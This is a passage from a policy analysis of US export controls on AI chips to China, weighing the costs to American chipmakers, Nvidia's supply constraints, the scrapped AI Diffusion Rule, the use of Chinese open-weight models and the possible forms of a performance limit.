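ITIF divided the lost sales among foreign rivals according to their existing shares of the world market. South Korean companies therefore gain $21 billion and Chinese companies only $9 billion, or 12%. This is hard to reconcile with ITIF's argument that Chinese chipmakers expand to serve whatever part of the AI chip market Nvidia leaves. If Chinese companies took most of the $77 billion, American firms' losses would be unchanged, but China's chip industry would gain several times more than ITIF estimated.

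### What happened to companies that lost Chinese customers

Crosignani and colleagues measured the losses that American suppliers suffered when BIS blacklisted their Chinese customers. They examined 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers, and compared each supplier's share price with the price that general market movements would predict. Over the 20 days after an announcement, the shares fell 2.5% further than predicted. That was $857 million for the average supplier, or about $130 billion across all 156, which is the study's best-known figure.

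The $130 billion is a total for more than a decade of blacklistings, though *Collateral Damage* attributes it to the chip controls of October 2022. Most of the Chinese targets made telecommunications, transport or electronic equipment. An index of the 30 largest American chip companies did fall 8% after the October 2022 announcement but later recovered.

A fall in share prices also reflects investors' expectations, and investors may have sold shares as a precaution. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual fund managers responded to export controls by selling shares in companies that export to China.

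Company accounts are better evidence of harm. The affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6% and their employment 6.6% relative to exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Banks reduced their term loans to these companies, charged them higher interest and set shorter repayment periods. For this part of the study, Crosignani and colleagues excluded 17 suppliers whose shares had not reacted most strongly to the first blacklisting. Including them gave similar but noisier results.

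The losses were this large partly because suppliers gave up more business than the rules required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often than before, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to blacklisted ones. Over the next three years, they found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. Sellers may be less cautious under a performance threshold, because they know exactly which chips they can sell to anyone. The remote access rule of November 2026 is closer to a blacklisting in this respect, because suppliers now have to know whom their customers serve.

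Crosignani and colleagues found no significant cut in capital spending and did not measure R&D. Their study supports the first part of the critics' argument, that lost customers mean lost revenue, but does not show whether research suffers.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compares R&D and patent filings at the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares, using their earnings calls to identify which had felt the effects of the controls. In the two years after the US blacklisted Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised R&D by about 30% over the previous two years. Patent filings rose 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies raised R&D by 68% and the others by 27%. Patent figures for that period were not yet available because patent offices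 publish applications with an 18-month delay.

Schumacher's result doesn't show that the 2022 controls helped chip firms. The controls covered AI chips and the machines for making them, so, as Schumacher points out, the companies they affected were the ones selling into the AI boom. The boom may have raised research spending by far more than the controls lowered it. The sample was also limited to the 30 companies in the index in September 2024, so it leaves out any company that had shrunk enough to drop out. The result is good evidence against a death spiral in those two years, but weak evidence that the controls cost the firms nothing.

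*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, uses monthly trade records from 2017 to August 2024. It finds that American chip exports to China fell 21% after the controls, about as much as an export tax of 4% to 7% would have caused. The records use broad categories that mix AI processors with ordinary ones, so the fall in AI chips alone was probably much steeper. The paper also cites another study that found less innovation among American suppliers of the controlled products.

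In the same records, American exports of chipmaking machines to China did not change significantly after the controls, but exports from other countries rose 66%, or about $11 billion a year. European exports rose 139% and Japanese exports 65%. American toolmakers thus seem to have missed out on growth more than they lost existing business. Some of the foreign gain may not last, since Chinese factories were stockpiling machines in 2024 and will need fewer later. Crosignani and colleagues found a similar pattern among blacklisted Chinese companies, which replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from their existing suppliers in US-allied countries.

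### When someone else will buy the chip

Few of the suppliers in the New York Fed study had a queue of other customers. Nvidia does. If a company has more orders than chips, it can sell elsewhere what it cannot sell in China. Let p be what the company would have received for a chip in China, q the price elsewhere, and s the share of withheld chips that other customers buy. The revenue lost on each withheld chip is

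p − s × q

If a chip sells for $30,000 both in China and elsewhere, the company loses the full $30,000 when s is zero, as ITIF assumed, and nothing when s is one. Chinese buyers might pay more, say $40,000, but if the company had to bear the 25% payment to the US government, it would keep $30,000 and again lose nothing by selling elsewhere.

CSIS's *Export Controls*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, argues that Nvidia cannot make this switch because the H200 and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, depend on separate supply chains.

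| Input | H200 | Vera Rubin | What would show that they compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | TSMC's 5–4-nanometre process | TSMC's 3-nanometre process | Full 5–4-nanometre lines, or TSMC converting them to 3-nanometre |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | CoWoS | CoWoS-L, a larger version | TSMC moving equipment or floor space from one version to the other |
| Memory | An older generation of HBM | HBM4 | Memory makers switching lines from older HBM to HBM4 |

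If Howell is right, H200 exports don't reduce the supply for American buyers, but a ban would cost Nvidia a lot because the production lines that make H200s would stand idle without those exports. If Howell is wrong, a ban would cost Nvidia little, but each H200 sold to China leaves fewer chips for American buyers. It is therefore inconsistent to claim both that exports don't reduce American supply and that a ban would cost Nvidia nothing.

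Howell leaves out Blackwell, the generation between the two, which competes with the H200 for memory and packaging. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, less than a fifth of data-centre revenue, and that sales of the best Blackwell chips were still growing. So for most of 2026, an H200 probably took the place of a Blackwell. Howell also writes that Nvidia has been giving newer chips priority for its production capacity, which suggests that the older chips use some of the same capacity. The case for separate supply chains should get stronger as Vera Rubin replaces Blackwell, provided that nobody else wants the older lines.

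Memory looks like the scarcest input. By the end of October Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and long-term memory contracts account for most of the increase. About $203 billion is due in the next financial year. Nvidia has also signed new packaging agreements and may prepay suppliers so they can expand faster.

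These sums show how hard Nvidia is working to secure supply, but they combine all types of memory and packaging. To settle the argument, officials would need to know how many wafers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron assign to each generation of HBM, how long a changeover takes, and how full TSMC's 5–4-nanometre lines are. BIS could ask for these figures to check exporters' promises about American supply.

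### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China were "essentially nil" in the autumn of 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Nvidia still reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026, up 65%. In the quarter to October 2026, it reported $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, of which licensed sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or 2%.

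Nvidia's growth alone does not show that it lost nothing, because it might have grown faster with sales to China. Better evidence is that its customers wanted more chips than it could deliver. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that on the November earnings call, Nvidia executive Colette Kress mentioned the new export rules and said she expected results to stay strong "with demand far exceeding supply".

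The investment bank Jefferies was less sure, forecasting that the November rules could remove $44 billion to $62 billion from Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% next year, to at least $600 billion, so the Jefferies range is at most 7% to 10% of the total. Kress told investors in December that the rules would not change Nvidia's forecast, because cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding other demand, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. Kress puts s close to one, while the Jefferies forecast implies a noticeably lower figure. Kress had a reason to reassure investors, but Nvidia's accounts over the next year will show whether the company's forecast was sound.

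Nvidia's official sales to China also understate how much it has earned from Chinese demand. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). Nvidia would have recorded those chips as sales to buyers elsewhere. Stricter enforcement could therefore cost it revenue that its accounts never attributed to China, although in a shortage other customers would probably buy those chips instead.

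The argument that lower revenue leads to less research is even weaker for Nvidia. The company expects operating expenses of about $11 billion this quarter, including all its research. That is 8.5% of revenue, less than half the share ITIF assumed for research alone. Nvidia's profit last quarter was $65 billion, nearly six times those expenses, so it could lose every licensed sale to China without having to cancel a project.

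Other companies are less able to absorb lost sales. Qualcomm used to supply processors for Huawei's phones, and CSIS reported that Qualcomm might lose more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024 after Huawei began using a Chinese-made chip. Beijing has also retaliated, banning the memory maker Micron from some Chinese infrastructure in May 2023. CSIS thinks the ban contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue that financial year, though the ban came only a few months before the year ended, during a worldwide slump in memory prices. Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips to China, according to ITIF.

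In late 2026, a tighter limit on AI chip exports would probably cost US chip firms little, because they could sell most of the blocked chips to other buyers. If demand for AI chips fell below supply, Nvidia would be left with chips it could not sell, as well as $390 billion of purchases it had promised to make. The same limit could therefore become expensive within a year, even if BIS did not change it.

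### The satellite precedent

Critics of export controls often cite what happened to American satellite makers. In the 1990s the United States dominated the market for commercial communications satellites, and companies often launched them on cheap Chinese rockets. After investigators concluded that two American companies had helped China work out why some launches had failed, Congress put commercial satellites on the munitions list. From March 1999 exporters needed a State Department licence even for sales to close allies.

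The American share of the market fell considerably over the following decade. Published figures for the fall vary widely because analysts count different satellites and measure the market by orders, launches or revenue. The European manufacturer Alcatel began selling satellites with no controlled American parts, so customers could launch them from China. Congress relaxed the law in 2013, and most commercial satellites moved back to the Commerce Department's list the following year, but the ban on exports to China stayed.

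Other changes came at the same time as the 1999 rule, which critics blame for the whole decline. Satellite orders dropped after the telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001, and European makers were improving anyway. A fair test would compare American sales to customers who cared about export licences with sales to those who did not, such as the US government and American broadcasters.

Export controls should cost AI chip makers less than they cost satellite makers. In 1999, satellite buyers could get a comparable product from a European company, whereas Nvidia's customers outside China have no foreign supplier that matches it in quality and volume. Satellite makers also competed for a small number of orders, so each lost contract left engineers and factories idle.

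The satellite rule covered every foreign customer, including those in allied countries, while the chip limits of 2022 applied mainly to China. The chip limits therefore become more like the satellite rule as licence requirements spread, as they did in November 2026 to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. Alcatel's customers wanted a satellite that Washington could not stop them from launching, and they got one because Alcatel, a capable rival to US firms, had decided it was worth building.

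## Estimate what other countries will buy and whom they will depend on

American limits on chip exports also affect buyers outside China. If Washington makes Nvidia's chips hard to get in Brazil or Malaysia, data centres there may turn to Huawei, and the United States may lose customers and influence. In the inequality for selling one more chip, f stands for the value of keeping those buyers. Analysts disagree about how large f is, and some think it is negative.

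Experts also use the word "dependence" for three different relationships. China has depended on American chips. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Other countries depend on the companies that equip their data centres, which today are nearly always American. And American companies increasingly build products on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

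A single export decision can affect different kinds of dependence in different ways. For example, selling H200s to China might keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software for longer, but it would also help them train models that American companies then adopt.

### The worldwide rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule was the only US attempt to set a limit for every country at once. It exempted some allies, barred exports to adversaries, and capped exports to about 120 countries in between, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. This middle group included Poland, India and Israel. Each country in this group had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, and operators that met American security standards could apply for more. The rule also restricted exports of AI model weights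 and set security requirements for storing advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains.

McGuire says in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* that the rule's main goal was to have as much of the world's AI computing power as possible "in data centers that we trust". Caps serve that goal by giving operators that want more chips a reason to accept inspections and screen their customers. They also shrink the supply available for smuggling and renting. Megaspeed's reported imports alone exceeded a whole country's basic allocation. Law professors Doni Bloomfield and Jeff Gordon write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (2026) that scrapping the rule helped leading Chinese AI companies use billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips through the cloud.

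Caps give Washington this leverage only if buyers can't get AI chips elsewhere. McGuire believes they can't. "The alternative to US AI chips is not Chinese AI chips," he told Tom's Hardware. "It's no AI chips." Opponents of the rule, including Nvidia, feared that capped countries would turn to Huawei. Huawei's output limits how many could have done so, since a country that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents above its cap would have needed more than a tenth of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026.

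In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration dropped the AI diffusion rule, whose caps might have sent buyers to Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". On the same day, BIS issued guidance warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates American export controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

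*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. BIS drafted a replacement, but the administration withdrew it in March 2026. The November 2026 licence requirements for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries overlap partly with the original rule, but they target places where BIS suspects diversion and leave most of the 120 countries without a cap.

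### The programme for exporting American AI

The administration set out to sell the middle countries complete systems instead of rationing their chips. The Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program under an executive order that followed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages with five layers: chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or education. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* sets out the terms. Commerce presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, is of US origin. Companies from China cannot take part. Selected groups get priority in BIS export licence reviews, help dealing with foreign governments, and faster referral for federal loans.

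In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, including one with the software company Salesforce (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then the administration had renamed the programme "American SI Exports", with "SI" standing for "super intelligence".

How much the programme adds to f depends on what buyers would have done without it. If a Gulf state was going to buy Nvidia chips anyway, government backing for the sale wins no customer from China. Commerce's criteria reflect this by favouring proposals that name the foreign competition and show that American help could change the buyer's choice. Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil doubt that this will be enough. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), they warn that unless the administration treats the programme as economic statecraft, it will end up approving deals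 that industry would have made regardless.

The rules also leave open the possibility that a sale of chips alone could qualify, which matters for the argument about influence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) distinguishes groups that keep a full package on offer from groups that form for one deal. The latter need only supply the layers that the deal requires.

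### Whether chips bring the rest with them

Supporters of exporting as much as possible expect countries that buy American chips to then use American models, software and standards. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, summarized this view as "Winning the AI race = market share." Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, pointed to fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, arguing that many countries bought theirs from Huawei because the United States could not put together a competing package.

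Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Huawei sells phones, laptops, factory equipment and technology for cars across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. AI systems will increasingly divide their work between such devices and data centres, so a company whose customers already own Huawei devices will have some reason to put Huawei chips in its data centre. As long as American chips are far better, that reason is too weak to matter. If their lead becomes small, whole countries could end up with all-Huawei systems. Brookings concludes that the United States should sell China good chips, but not the best ones, to weaken China's incentive to improve its own.

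The argument holds only if sales to China slow Huawei down, and the evidence for that from 2025 and 2026 is thin. Device owners must also care which chips run in a distant data centre, and Brookings gives no example of a buyer who chose Huawei's AI chips for that reason. Analysts can at least measure the performance gap. Huawei expects to have its Ascend 960DT ready in early 2027, and the chip should calculate about as fast on 8-bit numbers as the H200, which Nvidia released in 2023. Epoch AI thinks Huawei cannot close the gap this decade even if it meets every target on its roadmap.

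Once a country under a cap, such as Poland, has used up its allocation of US chips, its alternative to a Huawei chip is no chip, so it may accept a slower one. The ecosystem argument is therefore stronger against quantity caps on friendly countries than against limits on sales to China, which is the case Brookings used it for.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) rejects the 5G comparison. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to run Huawei's software, but an AI chip runs whatever model its owner loads. Of 103 Chinese models from 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Selling more chips to other countries might help Chinese models, because many companies and governments prefer open-weight models, which they can adapt and run privately, and most of the best ones are Chinese. Countries without a plan for their chips may also rent them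 out, and the largest foreign customers would probably be Chinese developers.

A country can buy American chips and still build on Chinese models. Approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates can import American chips without a licence, but the Emirati model K2-Think builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as does Singapore's national model, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

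Even Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order behind the programme, shares the worry. He wrote that the United States could subsidise data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models. He proposes that American model developers help build and operate the data centres, as OpenAI does under its "OpenAI for Countries" scheme. AI Frontiers also suggests renting out chips in American data centres, where the operator can screen customers and cut off those who break the rules.

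The reply is convincing about models, but it does not rule out influence from selling the chips themselves. A country with Nvidia data centres needs Nvidia's next generation of chips and has engineers trained on CUDA. Nvidia's share in China fell from 95% to about 40% in 2025, but governments on both sides forced much of that fall, so it is weak evidence of how easily a willing buyer would leave. ServerNews reports that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, says leading AI laboratories care much less about CUDA than they did two years ago, and that DeepSeek has released tools that make Huawei's chips easier to program. HiSilicon has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, influence through chips will fade faster than the programme's supporters expect.

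### What Huawei sells abroad

In late 2025 David Sacks wrote that China was exporting "Huawei chips + DeepSeek models" to developing countries, and that the United States would forfeit the race there unless it made its own technology just as easy to buy. AI Frontiers replied that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips.

On 17 September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in Shanghai that the company could not make enough to meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full international expansion. Huawei supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is especially strong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Xu did not name the countries or give a number. ServerNews reports that he did not expect Huawei to threaten Nvidia outside China for some time. Huawei had earlier announced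 global sales of its AI systems for data centres, so it does want foreign customers.

Xu had little reason to understate Huawei's reach, so this is good evidence that capped countries could not have switched to Huawei in large numbers in 2026. It is much weaker evidence of what they would prefer, because they could hardly obtain Huawei's systems. Huawei is short of chips, its systems use a lot of electricity for the work they do, and BIS has warned that using them breaks American law. Any of these could keep foreign sales low, and removing one might change little while the others remain.

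The constraint may also loosen. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the Ascend 950DT next year, and Huawei has brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. AI Frontiers used the old schedule when it wrote in December 2025 that Huawei would have no chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. Xu also said that China could not accept a future in which others decide whether to sell it chips. Until Chinese factories meet domestic demand, each chip Huawei exports makes it slightly harder for China to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

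### Where the 61% comes from

Sacks was closer to the truth about models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models reached "roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models" on OpenRouter, an American service that developers use to send requests to many AI models. They use the figure to argue that three years of chip restrictions failed.

The 61% figure covers one week in February 2026. Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the roughly 8.7 trillion tokens that went to the ten most used models on OpenRouter that week, according to Aigazine's *Chinese AI Models Account for 61% of OpenRouter Token Usage*. AI companies count and charge for text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The calculation leaves out every model below the top ten. If, hypothetically, those models had processed another 4 trillion tokens, a quarter of them through Chinese models, the Chinese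 share would have been about 50%.

Much of the result also comes from one model, MiniMax's M2.5. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that M2.5 handled 2.45 trillion tokens that week, nearly triple its earlier volume, mostly because programmers were using it to write code. If its volume had stayed at the earlier level and nothing else had changed, the Chinese share would have been about 52%.

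Even so, use of Chinese models has grown. OpenRouter's study *State of AI* (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of all traffic on OpenRouter, which exceeded 20 trillion tokens a week. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that total downloads of Chinese open models had passed those of American ones by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026.

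| Source | Period | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Peak weeks of 2025 | All OpenRouter tokens, open-weight Chinese models only | Nearly 30% |
| Aigazine | One week in February 2026 | OpenRouter tokens sent to the top ten models | 61% |
| Minevich | August 2026 | All OpenRouter tokens | Over 60% |
| Uren | August 2026 | OpenRouter requests from the United States | Between 30% and 60% |
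| *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* | Papers up to August 2026 | Open-weight use in AI research papers built on one model family | 60.5% |

The last row, from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is a share of open-weight use only, so it cannot confirm the OpenRouter figures even though the numbers nearly match. The row above it is a range because the House report, as described in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), states that 60% of American requests went to open-weight models, "most of them Chinese". eWeek's headline, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, attributes the whole 60% to Chinese models.

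OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. It attracts developers who compare models and switch between them. Its data leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes American companies look weaker than they are. The data also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, which hides some use of Chinese models. According to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, the head of China's National Data Administration put the country's consumption above 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. OpenRouter handled about a fiftieth of that in August.

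Token share is also a poor measure of spending. The House report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If Chinese models process 60 of every 100 tokens and American models process the rest at ten times the price, Chinese developers receive about 13% of the spending. At 30 times the price, they receive less than 5%. Someone who wants American companies to earn enough to pay for research can therefore see little damage in the same traffic that will alarm someone who worries about whose models developers learn to build on.

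### American companies on Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen published the House report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All three said they choose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and Airbnb found that closed models offered "limited flexibility" to adapt them to its needs.

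The three cases do not establish how much companies depend on Chinese models. Airbnb said in July that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports. SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, bought Cursor in August, so Cursor has an alternative that most companies lack.

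Depending on a downloaded model is different from depending on a supplier, because Beijing cannot switch off a copy that is already on Airbnb's servers. But Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models, and Outlook India reports that it is considering limits on foreign access to the best ones. American users would then keep their current models, which would become outdated. The committees also worry about security flaws that ordinary tests may miss, though Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and notes that DoorDash already treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

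A tighter chip limit probably would not reduce American use of Chinese models soon. American customers mostly run these models on American chips, so China's chip shortage does not limit that use. To reduce American use, a tighter limit would have to make the models worse or their releases less frequent. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes open models as a route to AI leadership that avoids some of China's disadvantages, because cheap deployment in factories, logistics and robots generates data that American companies cannot easily get.

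The shortage of American open-weight models probably matters more. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* found OpenAI's open model in only 0.7% of papers and Google's in 1.9%. The committees concluded that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance customers want, and proposed a national initiative with public computing power to build one. Their 12 proposals, summarised in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. Uren prefers building an American alternative to obstructing the Chinese models.

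### Buyers who cannot plan

Foreign buyers also have to guess what Washington will do next. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware in spring 2026 that existing business was continuing much as usual but that companies could not plan. They might build a data centre in a country that is embargoed within a month or a year. Some were holding back investment, while others were hurrying to build before the rules changed again. Southeast Asia drew more than $55 billion of investment in 2025. Uncertainty can lead buyers to purchase earlier, so strong sales today do not show that they trust their supplier.

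Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, argues that companies will not build billion-dollar businesses on technology that could disappear with the next regulation. But his evidence in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) comes from China, where companies lost access outright and the government pushed them towards Huawei. Operators in Brazil or Thailand have faced neither a cutoff nor that kind of government pressure.

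How much distrust it takes to reduce American sales depends on how good the Chinese alternative is. Suppose an operator values an American system at 100 and a Chinese one at 60, and would lose the whole value of the American system if Washington cut it off. It will buy American as long as it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 40%. If Chinese systems improve to 90, it will switch once it thinks the chance is above 10%. Real operators would tolerate more risk, because their chips would keep working after a cut-off. But unstable rules reduce American sales more as Huawei's chips get better and easier to buy, and sales figures from 2026 cannot measure that effect.

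The clearest shock to trust so far involved AI models rather than chips. On 12 June 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way to bypass their safeguards against hacking. The order covered citizens of allied countries, including the 18 that the Diffusion Rule would have exempted. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. BIS lifted the order after 18 days.

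Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three reactions abroad that they do not consider a coincidence. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could download it and run it themselves. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". The order may explain the advertising, but developers need much longer than a day to build a model, so these projects must have started earlier. The OpenRouter figures also don't show a rush to Chinese models, which had 61% of traffic among the top ten models in February and a little over 60% of all traffic in August. Those percentages have different bases, so comparing them would miss a moderate shift, and a government's decision in June to build its own model would not affect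 them for a year or more.

Bloomfield and Gordon think American policy swings because controls now hurt the companies Washington relies on. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American R&D and was a major customer for new technology, so companies accepted limits on sales to communist countries. By 2024 its share was 19%, and companies that earned much of their revenue in China lobbied hard against the limits. They propose research tax credits for the affected companies, which would give them less reason to fight strict controls and help keep the rules stable. Credits might have steadied the rules on the H20 and H200, but they would not have prevented the June order, which BIS issued over a suspected security flaw.

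## Choose a form of limit when the estimates are uncertain

BIS has to set a limit before anyone knows how many chips smugglers bring into China or how soon Huawei will get more memory. Officials can still choose the form of the limit. Each form requires them to know different things and does different damage if their estimates are wrong.

| Form of limit | What officials must know | Most harmful error | How the error would show |
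|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance threshold | What a chip of that performance lets China do | Limiting the wrong specification, or keeping the line after Chinese chips pass it | Sellers design a chip just under the line, or nobody buys what is allowed |
| Set number of generations behind | Nvidia's product schedule | Assuming Chinese chips will keep pace | Permitted chips pull far ahead of Huawei's |
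| Level with China's best volume chip | What Huawei can make, and how many | Overrating Huawei | Permitted chips outperform Huawei's in use |
| Cap on total computing power, or its ratio to America's | Both countries' stocks of chips | Undercounting smuggled and rented chips | Late, through an indictment or a revised estimate |
| Volume cap tied to US sales | Each seller's American shipments | Setting the fraction too high | Licence and customs records |
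| Fee on each sale | The harm each chip does, and how easily buyers switch | A fee too small to change orders | Orders stay the same when the fee rises |
| Case-by-case licences | The buyer, use and effect of every sale | Approving sales for political reasons | Only if someone releases the records |

### Three rules, one starting chip

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, told The Cipher Brief that chips above a set performance level should never go to countries of concern, whatever use the buyer states. Exporters can follow a fixed limit like that without guessing what officials think of a customer.

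Congress is close to writing a performance limit into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. A version that Mast (2026) proposed in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would ban exports to China of any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or 4,800 or more if the chip goes on sale after 1 January 2026. BIS could therefore license an H200, whose TPP is about 16,000, but not a new chip a third as powerful. The lower threshold would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit under the limit, as it did in 2022 and 2023. But BIS could not change either number until two years after the Commerce Secretary had sent Congress a national AI strategy, so it could not quickly correct a mistake. Eastland reports that the act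 now aims to block Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months.

The Trump administration has preferred to set the limit relative to the best American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and officials later planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. This rule is easy to apply because it requires no intelligence about China, but its main flaw is that it therefore doesn't take conditions there into account.

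John Moolenaar would instead base the limit on China's own chips. In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American firms sell China chips at most marginally better than the best one it makes "at a commercially relevant scale". BIS would compare the chips' processing performance, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly intelligence assessment. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan, in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), would let exports match China's latest widely available chip. They exclude prototypes so that Chinese companies cannot raise the limit by making only a few advanced chips.

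These rules can diverge. Suppose China's best volume chip scores 100 on performance, America's best chip scores 400, and the American chip two generations older scores 100. A fixed threshold of 100, a rule of two generations behind and a rule of matching China would all set the limit at 100. If American performance doubles in the next generation while China's best volume chip improves by a quarter, the fixed threshold stays at 100, the two-generation rule allows 200 and the matching rule allows 125.

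| New generations | America's best | China's best in volume | Fixed threshold allows | Two generations behind allows | Matching China allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 800 | 125 | 100 | 200 | 125 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 156 | 100 | 400 | 156 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 195 | 100 | 800 | 195 |

After one generation, the fixed threshold permits only chips worse than China's own, so it works almost like a ban. The generations rule permits a chip 1.6 times as good as China's best after one generation and four times as good after three. If China bought 500,000 chips after the first generation, it would gain 50 million units of performance under the fixed threshold, 62.5 million under the matching rule and 100 million under the generations rule.

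If Chinese chips had also doubled, the last two rules would have continued to permit the same chip. Choosing the generations rule is therefore a bet that Chinese chips will keep pace with Nvidia's, but Phillips-Robins and Tan note that Huawei expects its chips to improve more slowly.

### What counts as China's best chip

The matching rule depends on an estimate that officials have already got badly wrong, or at least failed to define. Moolenaar cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000, and Huawei shipped roughly that many. Many of those chips contained foreign parts, so the Commerce Department's figure may have been closer to the number made entirely from Chinese parts. A matching rule has to specify whether chips built from stockpiled foreign parts count.

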